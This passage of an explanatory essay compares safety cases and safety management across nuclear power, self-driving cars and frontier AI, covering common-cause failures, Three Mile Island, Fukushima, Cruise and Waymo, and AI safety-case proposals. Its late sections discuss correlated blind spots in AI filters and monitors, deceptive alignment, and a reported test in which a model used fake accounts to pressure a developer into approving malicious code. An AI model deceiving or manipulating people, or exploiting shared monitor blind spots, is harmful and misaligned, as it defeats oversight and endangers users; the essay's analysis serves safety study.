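1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic putting the wrong oil in both pumps. The shared cause then strikes once in 10,000 demands. The chance that both systems fail separately is (9/10,000)², or less than one in a million, so it adds almost nothing. The yearly chance becomes

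1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million.

This is a hundred times worse, although neither system has become less reliable. A third identical pump would hardly help if the mechanic used the same oil in it too. Reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1% would lower the yearly chance to about one in nine million. Engineers do this by using different types of pump, putting them in separate rooms and having different people maintain them.

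Leaving out the shared cause could also lead engineers to exclude the whole sequence from design-basis analysis. ONR says that they typically leave out sequences with a frequency below one in 10 million a year. This sequence falls below that cut-off in the first calculation and well above it in the second.

The 10% is hard to measure because such failures are rare, so regulators and researchers from several countries pool their records, as *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) explains. A percentage taken from past failures partly allows for causes that nobody has listed, since it counts every joint failure whether or not an analyst predicted it. But it reflects only the kinds of equipment and the conditions in the records. Digital controls raise the problem again because a software error can affect every copy at once. In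 March 2026 the NRC released two draft volumes on the subject, titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, and stuck open. Water was escaping, but the gauge the operators relied on showed a rising level. They concluded that the circuit had too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and its fuel was undamaged.

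Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell its other customers when they could safely turn off the pumps. Colleagues in another department worried that his instruction might cause different problems, and the company sent nothing. The NRC had also investigated the event but did not alert operators at other plants to the mistake.

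On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as those at Davis-Besse had done. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on public health.

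This was a failure of safety management. People had investigated the near miss and worked out the right instruction, but nobody made sure it reached the operators who needed it. A better risk calculation would probably not have helped, because an NRC study had already found in 1975 that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

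Within a year, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports from all their plants, distributes the lessons and sends teams to check whether plants have acted on them. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience. Plants improved their simulators and valve indicators, and rewrote their emergency procedures. The old procedures required operators to diagnose the accident before choosing a response. The new ones let them respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, which also helps when nobody has predicted the cause.

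### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was designed in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves from an earthquake in Chile. Its owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. About fifty minutes later a tsunami of roughly 14 metres flooded the site, where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down.

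One flood disabled nearly everything here, whereas the two cooling systems in the earlier calculation failed for separate reasons or, occasionally, a shared one. If such a flood comes once in 1,000 years and always disables both systems, the yearly chance of losing them is one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the figure for independent failures.

The safety analysis assumed too low a height for the sea, and TEPCO's management had reason to doubt it. In 2008 the company's engineers used a government panel's warning about offshore earthquakes to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the accident.

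Kroll and colleagues include Fukushima among the disasters in which people knew about the hazard but did not act on it. That is fair, although the 2008 figure was a trial calculation from a disputed theory, and Japanese courts have disagreed about whether managers should have acted on it. TEPCO could have found the cliff edge without settling the dispute, by asking what would happen if water flooded the site. It could then have fitted watertight doors or put a generator and its switchgear on higher ground.

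After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and introduced stricter rules on tsunamis and severe accidents the next year. American plants had to acquire portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up two national depots with spares. In Britain, the first response from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) included a recommendation to revisit its principles once the lessons were clear (Thompson, Allmark and colleagues, 2015, *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles*).

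The accident record gives a rough check on the industry's calculations. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, twice the international goal of one in 10,000 for existing plants. But with only three accidents, the true average could plausibly be from one in 1,600 to one in 23,000. That range includes the goal, so the record doesn't show that the industry missed it, though it does rule out an average of one in a million.

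### AI in nuclear plants

In 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear plants. Its grid sorts uses by how independently the AI acts and how serious its failure would be. The regulators advise companies to start from existing engineering principles, consider the people who will work with the AI, design the surrounding system with the AI's failures in mind, manage the AI throughout its life, and document the argument that it is safe. These principles are sensible, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology.

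ONR has explored the question of evidence in a *regulatory sandbox*, where companies and regulators work through a possible use together before anyone applies for permission. After a pilot in 2023, it ran a larger project with four nuclear companies from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the project's two uses: finding defects in X-ray images of welds and separating intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste. Both involved models that do one task and stop learning before use.

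The participants drafted parts of a safety case around three claims: that the company has defined the requirements well enough, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. The weld example shows how hard the second claim can be to support. Nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds, so there are few images of real defects for training or testing. Developers can create artificial images, but someone must then show that these resemble images of real defects.

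A human inspector would not necessarily catch the model's mistakes. Suppose the inspector and the model each miss one defect in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same defect about once in 10,000. If 10% of their misses are shared, perhaps because some cracks are faint and hard for both to see, both would miss about one in 1,000. The overlap could grow if inspectors look less carefully at images the model has passed. The participants also worried that inspectors would lose their skills.

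ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with British regulation. This finding was not an approval, because the project examined concepts and had limited information about them. According to the same report, there are few examples of AI in operation at nuclear plants, particularly in safety-related work. Most early uses are modest. By 2025, for example, staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California were using generative AI to search the plant's documents.

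Research that ONR commissioned and published in April 2026 found no suitable way yet to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but found that companies could use AI in many applications if they combined it with conventional technology. One resulting document, ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), notes that progress will depend on research outside the nuclear industry. Attitudes have nevertheless changed quickly. Bye (2026) recalls in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on teams of people and AI, that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence.

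AI also now helps to write the safety documents. Since June 2026 ONR has expected companies to disclose where they used AI in a safety case and to check the results. ONR itself used AI, with human oversight, to help draft its new principles, which ask engineers to avoid complexity in safety systems and to ensure that internal faults are evident when they occur. Both expectations would be hard to meet with a large neural network, so plants are likely to use AI for advice or inspection well before they use it to control emergency cooling.

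### How much carries over to AI models

Nuclear engineers know what they have to prevent, because a reactor is safe if its operators can control the chain reaction, remove the heat and contain the radioactive material. They also know from well-understood physics that the fuel still produces about 6 or 7% of its full-power heat just after shutdown, and that this falls below 1% within a day. They can therefore calculate how much cooling the fuel will need even if they don't know why the pumps stopped.

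Touzet and colleagues point out that developers of advanced AI have no comparable blueprint, because they train a model instead of designing its internal logic. There is also no short list of severe outcomes for a general-purpose model, whose users may ask for help with subjects as different as programming and chemistry. This makes severe accident analysis harder to apply to AI, because the method depends on knowing the few conditions that most failures would lead to.

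Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as so new that safety has to be reinvented. They argue that risk arises in the whole system in which people use a model, and that safety engineers already know how to study such systems. This is convincing for a particular use, such as the airline's scheduling agent, but less convincing for the company that sells the underlying model and doesn't know what its customers will connect it to.

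Safeguards can fail together in AI systems as well as in nuclear plants. Suppose a developer uses one filter to block dangerous requests and a separate monitor to catch harmful answers, and each misses one dangerous case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same case only once in a million. But if the developer built both from the same model, they may well share blind spots. Unlike a tsunami, people who want dangerous answers will also search for those blind spots and tell one another what they find.

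Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependences. A developer could not use the nuclear industry's percentages, but it could measure its own by collecting 1,000 attacks that got past the filter and trying them on the monitor. If 300 also get past the monitor, the combined failure rate for attacks like these is 300 times the product of the two separate rates. The test would not cover attacks that nobody has tried.

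## Requiring both: self-driving vehicles

Regulators have gone further with self-driving vehicles than with any other AI system in asking for both a safety case and a safety management system (SMS). A self-driving car is easier to assess than a general-purpose model because it has one task and a crash is clearly a harm. But much of its software is learned, and it encounters combinations of people, weather and roadworks that no engineer has listed.

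### Joining the two instruments

A safety case can describe the SMS and use it as evidence. Under Britain's offshore oil rules, for example, a platform's operator has to show in its safety case that it has identified the major accident hazards and controlled the risks, that its management system is adequate, and that it has arranged for audits. The safety case has to cover the management system because a claim that gas leaks will be rare, for instance, is only true if somebody keeps inspecting the valves.

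A description of a safety management system is weak evidence. The number of reports and how long managers took to act on each would be much more convincing.

The SMS can also keep the safety case up to date. Staff watch for signs that a claim or assumption is no longer true, and engineers then revise the argument. A company that uses both can still miss a hazard that the safety case leaves out, because the SMS is meant to catch such hazards but mostly measures what the safety case lists.

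### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rules | Safety case | SMS | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Required | Required, with audits | Not yet in force; due at the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Required | Required, with audits | Adopted; binds manufacturers only where a country puts it into law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Required, as a "safety concept" | Required, with a certificate | In force since September 2022 |
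| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US federal law | Not required | Not required | Voluntary guidance in preparation |

The two UN texts contain the same rules under different treaties. Countries voted for both on 24 June 2026, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, under which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others. The other text belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Regulation 185 will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13 countries,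 have objected.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case its "center of gravity". The manufacturer must argue that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is built for. An SMS must cover the vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. It must use what it learns to revise its list of hazards, which makes the SMS responsible for keeping the safety case current.

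The rules set few pass marks. A manufacturer has to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and explain how it measured its coverage of the conditions the vehicle will meet. This stops it from relying on ten million miles driven in easy conditions. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, since road testing is one of the three required kinds of testing. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

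The system must also drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lets each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard and does not presume that any method is better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore judge their cars against quite different ideas of a competent and careful driver.

The European Union has required something similar for four years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle to have a certificate for its SMS, valid for at most three years. The manufacturer must also submit a safety concept supported by a hazard analysis, for which the regulation suggests FMEA, fault trees or STPA. The approval authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the vehicle matches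 it.

The EU defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable conditions. This seems an easier standard than the UN's, because some people drive drunk or distracted. Manufacturers have to meet the EU standard in each safety-relevant scenario as well as overall, so excellent performance on main roads cannot make up for dangerous performance at junctions.

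Approval has so far covered at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) made unlimited registrations possible for one use, cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The European Commission (2026) told a member of the European Parliament in January that it was working to remove the limit, which it called the biggest remaining barrier.

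Britain's Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a licensed operator must oversee vehicles that have no responsible person on board. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to the Act, recommended a safety case, but the Act leaves the details of the evidence to regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

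American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A safety case fits this system badly, because two competent assessors can disagree about an argument. The United States voted for the UN text, but Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not copy it into its own rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary programme of evaluation and oversight, and in July 2026 the agency asked for comments on new guidance, also voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include a chapter on safety cases and another on SMSs, and comments stay open until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand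 the agency's powers and replace the differing state rules.

The UN rules are already under revision. In October 2026 Japan asked how they should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from detecting the road to choosing a path. After a crash, investigators may be unable to work out why such a model acted as it did. The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, partly so that manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. That would speed up fixes to the model, but also mean relying on the company's procedures when an update makes its old test results no longer apply.

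### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Two standards address what the safety case should contain. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. McDermid and colleagues observe that engineers had assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended, and that the car industry had perhaps overlooked the issue.

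The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight | Area 2: low sun hides a traffic light from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an oddity that the car would handle correctly | Area 3: an oddity that the car would get wrong |

Engineers shrink the known unsafe area by changing the design or restricting the car's use, for example by keeping it off certain roads at sunset. They then test again, and if the car handles the scenario safely, the scenario counts as known and safe. To shrink the unknown unsafe area, they first have to find the scenarios in it, so they vary simulated scenes at random, drive long distances with a safety driver, and study events after launch. Each scenario they discover moves into the known unsafe area, and they can then work on it.

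Test driving reveals common scenarios much faster than rare ones. Suppose a car would mishandle 1,000 unknown scenarios, each occurring on average once in 10 million miles. A test drive of 10 million miles should reveal about 630 of them. If each occurred only once in a billion miles, the same drive would reveal about ten. Together, the other 990 would still occur about once every million miles, and nearly every occurrence would be new to the engineers. A large fleet will encounter such scenarios every week, so discovery has to continue after the cars are on sale.

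UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of things that earlier projects forgot, and the company has to consider them and justify leaving any out. The lists are a practical way for companies to learn about hazards that surprised others, though like any checklist they draw on past cases. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard doesn't set a crash rate or require any particular design or test.

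### When a measurement reopens a claim

UL 4600 also gives safety performance indicators a stricter role than they have in aviation. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to treat the claim as false until somebody has resolved the problem.

Take an invented robotaxi company in the United States, where drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The company claims that its cars pass such a bus illegally at most once in 10,000 encounters. The indicator is the number of illegal passes per week. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, a rate exactly at the limit would produce 0.2 illegal passes a week on average. With an average of *m*, the chance of two or more in one week is

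1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*)

which is 1.8% for *m* = 0.2. A threshold of two would therefore cause a false alarm about once a year. If the true rate rose to ten times the limit, the chance would be 59% a week, and the company would usually find out within a fortnight. It would not have to wait for a car to hit a child.

One week, the cars illegally pass two school buses. The safety manager keeps the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day while engineers watch the recordings. Both buses had stopped on the far side of a wide road, and a van hid the stop arm. The tests behind the claim included only buses directly ahead, so the results are still correct but no longer support the claim. The engineers add the new scenario to the hazard log, change the software and extend the tests. They also reopen a claim about crossing guards' stop signs because it depends on the same detector.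 After the software change, the company would need 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass, or about 15 weeks, to support the original rate at 95% confidence from road use alone.

In a similar case in Austin, Texas, the school district reported that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had illegally passed its buses 19 times during the autumn term of 2025. Several of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. No child was hurt, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to change the software again. The evidence came from cameras on the district's buses. An independent source matters because a car that fails to recognise a stop arm will not record that it ignored one. The airline's count of overdue inspections stayed at zero for the same reason.

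Choosing what to measure is harder when no law defines the error. GlobalAutoRegs reports that research the European Commission presented to the UN group in October 2026 tested two candidate indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The higher score means that distance would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88% of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms would still be false. Such an indicator is better for noticing that a fleet has begun to drive too close than for predicting any one crash.

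### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases* in 2015. In these, software links the claims to live data, so that engineers can see which parts of the argument to review when the data change. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues extended the idea to frontier AI in 2024. In their proposal, if a model's measured ability to carry out cyberattacks rose, the software would automatically flag every claim that relied on the model being too weak to do so.

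Lee and colleagues build on this work. They describe a tool that updates the safety case as test and monitoring results arrive, another that a regulator or outside assessor uses to check it, and a registry that stores approved versions so auditors can trace changes. They try their templates on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

This would be an improvement for a scheduling agent whose supplier may replace the model every three months. The airline could rerun its tests on the day of the update and see which claims the results no longer supported. But software can update a number without anyone checking whether it is still the right one to measure. It would not flag the mechanics who have to finish nine inspections before morning, because the airline never wrote a claim about them.

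### Waymo's evidence

Waymo has published its method for writing a safety case, though not the case itself. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Francesca Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into those from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, from its driving behaviour, and from running the service. The safety case's top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Reviewers judge separately whether the argument is sound and whether the evidence is good enough. A later paper lists twelve criteria that a software release must meet. Outsiders can criticise the method but cannot check whether Waymo's list of hazards is complete.

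Outsiders can check much of Waymo's crash record. Waymo compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same cities. It limits the human figures to similar vehicles and streets, then adjusts them for where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Through September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about 0.02 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with about 0.22 for human drivers, or 91% fewer. The rate of crashes with any injury was about 80% lower.

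This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average driver on these streets. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. There is much less evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles is too short a distance for a useful comparison. The average also covers many versions of the software, and it can look excellent while a particular fault, such as passing school buses, goes uncorrected.

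The UN rules also use a careful driver as the standard, not an average one. In 2022 Waymo compared its system with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road, using its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 cases where the simulated car had to respond to someone else's mistake, Waymo's system avoided twelve collisions and the attentive driver avoided ten, so its advantage over a careful driver was two crashes in a small simulation.

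### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software did not identify or track them. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact so that it would not block a busy street, and this control for one hazard created a worse one.

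Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving would probably not have revealed it, so somebody had to think of it in advance. Somebody could have, since human drivers sometimes drag people too. In an STPA, an analyst asking when the action "pull over" would be unsafe could well have answered "when someone is under the car".

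The management failures came afterwards. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators the next day. Staff tried to show the regulators a video, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not tell them about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Although Cruise had described an SMS in its 2022 safety report, driverless cars with the same software kept running in San Francisco for three weeks, until California suspended the company's permits.

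Koopman pointed out in 2024 that neither review set out to recommend changes to Cruise's safety engineering. The reviews therefore don't establish whether Cruise's analysts had missed the hazard or had listed it and judged it too unlikely to matter. In his own analysis, Koopman criticises the car for moving again without an accurate picture of where the pedestrian was. He also questions the industry's reliance on a *minimal risk condition*, which EU law defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's car was already in a stopped state when it moved to reach a better one. In September 2026 British officials sent the UN group a list of open questions about this condition, including what a vehicle should do after reaching it. NHTSA's list of possible guidance chapters includes one on behaviour after a crash.

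## Safety cases for frontier AI

A self-driving car has one task, so its manufacturer can write a safety case for particular roads, speeds and weather. A frontier AI developer may sell the same model to people who write software, run laboratories or schedule aircraft maintenance, and must decide whether to release it before knowing what most of them will do with it. In 2024 researchers began to work out which arguments a safety case for such a model could use.

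### The proposals of 2024

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published that March by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, sets out the main arguments that a developer can make. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it or its user tried. In a *control* argument, the developer claims that safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and limited permissions, would prevent it from causing one. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it wouldn't. In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on the judgment of trusted AI advisers, for a time when people can no longer judge the evidence themselves.

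For its scheduling agent, the airline could argue that the agent's account has no permission to alter the protected copy of the deadlines (inability), that the blocking program holds any overdue aircraft (control), and that the agent reliably follows the manufacturer's schedule (trustworthiness). An engineer could check the permissions in minutes and test the blocking program overnight. To support the trustworthiness claim, the engineer would have to know how the agent behaves on nights nobody has tested. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and to need the harder ones as models improved.

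In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) considered how companies and governments might use safety cases. The developer writes the safety case before a major decision, an independent reviewer looks for flaws, and the company's board or a regulator decides. Everyone assumes the model is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it isn't.

Buhl and colleagues also explain how a safety case differs from a frontier safety framework, the policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds and promises safeguards for models that cross them. A safety case covers one model rather than all of a company's models. The developer can use it to show that it followed its framework, but must also justify the framework by arguing that a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. A company with badly chosen thresholds could therefore follow its framework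 and still not have a safety case.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model, with the objective that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million. British nuclear inspectors would stop seeking improvements at the same level of risk for accidents that kill 100. The supporting evidence includes a report on how the company identified risks, experts' views on which capabilities would be dangerous, test results and a forecast of how the model might improve after release. None of this evidence yields a probability anywhere near one in 10 million, so somebody still has to judge that a model below the capability limits meets the objective. Buhl and colleagues say they meant the sketch only as an illustration, not as a sufficient case.

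### Arguing that a model cannot help with a cyberattack

Later in 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including Buhl, published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It is the template that Feakins and colleagues criticise for resting a claim of "no risk" directly on test scores. The developer lists the ways in which the model could contribute to a serious attack, which the template calls risk models. It then chooses *proxy tasks*, smaller tasks that the model would have to manage before it could contribute in that way, and tests the model on them. An invented case along these lines might run as follows:

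- **Top claim.** Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of severe cyberattacks.
- **Claim 1.** The developer has identified every way in which the model could add substantially to that risk. One is that it lets a person with modest skills break into a company's network.
- **Claim 2.** The model could not do this unless it could also complete a set of practice exercises.
- **Claim 3.** The model cannot complete the exercises, however skilfully somebody uses it.
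- **Evidence.** In 200 attempts at the exercises, the model never succeeded.

Claim 1 has the same completeness problem as the airline's hazard log. But the weakest step is from the evidence to Claim 3, because the developer needs to show that the model cannot succeed for anyone and has shown only that it did not succeed in these tests.

Even the statistics fall short. By the 3/*n* formula, 200 failures rule out only success rates above about 1.5% per attempt. An attacker can also keep trying. At a rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one success in another 200 attempts is

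1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The same result holds for any number of tests. Even if a model fails in all *n* tests, the developer cannot rule out, at the usual confidence level, that an attacker who tries *n* times will very probably succeed at least once.

The attacker may also be better at using the model than the testers were, because people keep finding better instructions and supporting software for a model after its release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. But an inability argument needs an upper bound, which Buhl and colleagues try to supply with a safety margin. Their hypothetical developer allows for a year of improvements in instructions and supporting software, plus some further training, and must write a new safety case once improvements exceed the margin. Choosing the size of the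 margin requires forecasting, and forecasters have often underestimated AI.

A model's refusal to attempt an exercise is also ambiguous, because the model may be able to do it but unwilling. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted each refusal as a success when testing GPT-6 Astra, which risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Both choices assume that a model is capable until shown otherwise, as an inability argument requires. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI presents its treatment of refusals as a technical method when it is a decision about which kind of error to prefer.

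The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is ceasing to work for the strongest models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and found no resulting harm. But a company that sells such a model can hardly argue that the model is unable to help with a cyberattack, so its safety case has to rely on control and trustworthiness.

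### The objections from York

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that most of this research starts at the wrong point. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and argue about a particular "deployment window". The developer trains a model, finds nothing unacceptable, and gives that as the reason to release it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with jet engines. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but that test is one step among many, and the engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

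An AI developer makes comparable decisions long before release, such as whether to remove material about biological weapons from the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case that starts with the finished model can leave these decisions out.

Clymer's and Buhl's groups both justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues also object that the record of safety cases there doesn't support the AI version if it leaves out the techniques those industries rely on. Their reasoning is valid, but the record itself is limited. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even if most practitioners think they do.

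The two schools also disagree about how much the organisation matters. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI implied that arguments based on a company's culture and training are relevant only to less capable models. Feakins and colleagues argue that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people around it. The 737 MAX case supports their view, because Boeing had a test pilot's contrary result and did not act on it.

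Evidence about design will be weaker for an AI model than for a jet engine. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will respond to a bird strike, but there is no equivalent calculation for how a change to the training data will affect what a model does when a user asks it to run a company's payroll. More of the safety argument for a model will therefore have to rest on tests and outside controls.

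As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues drew a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events: the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

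They work through the weapons branch in more detail. The training data is so large that some dangerous information will always remain in it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect too, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. A named risk owner then has to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human feedback makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

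This explains how the controls fit together better than a table of test scores would, but it is still thin as a safety case. Its top goal doesn't specify a level of risk, although the paper states elsewhere that some risk always remains. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so it cannot show that any one model is safe. The paper also quotes the ISO/IEC definition of a hazardous event, but its example is a capability rather than an event. An event requires somebody to use the capability, so the argument should specify who would use it and how.

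Ibrahim Habli, one of the authors, had already published a broader proposal with Richard Hawkins and other York colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and states the trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the technical argument about the model to the argument about the people and institutions that use it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes paying attention to context and matching effort to risk. At the airline, the engineers would have to consider whether the agent gives the same mechanics all the night work, and whether tired mechanics then miss cracks. The approach works well for a particular use of a general-purpose model, but the company that trained the model has no single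 workplace to examine and would have to argue about kinds of use.

### Evidence or argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2025. He argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they damage people's ability to reason honestly about risk. He would rather developers published risk reports, in which they present the evidence on how dangerous their models are without having to conclude that the models are safe.

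Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case, the kind that Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". They think Greenblatt is repeating their own criticism, perhaps unintentionally. Their remedy is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

That answers only part of the objection. Suppose a developer's staff honestly believe that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that competitors will release similar models whatever they do. In a risk report they can write "2%" and let the public argue about it. A safety case has to conclude that the model is safe enough, so the staff must either stop the release or find a way to reach that conclusion. If the company does not really intend to stop, having to write a safety case puts the staff under pressure to deceive themselves. But a company that publishes only risk reports gives up the presumption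 that it may not proceed without an adequate argument. The choice between the two formats depends largely on whether anybody has the power to stop the release.

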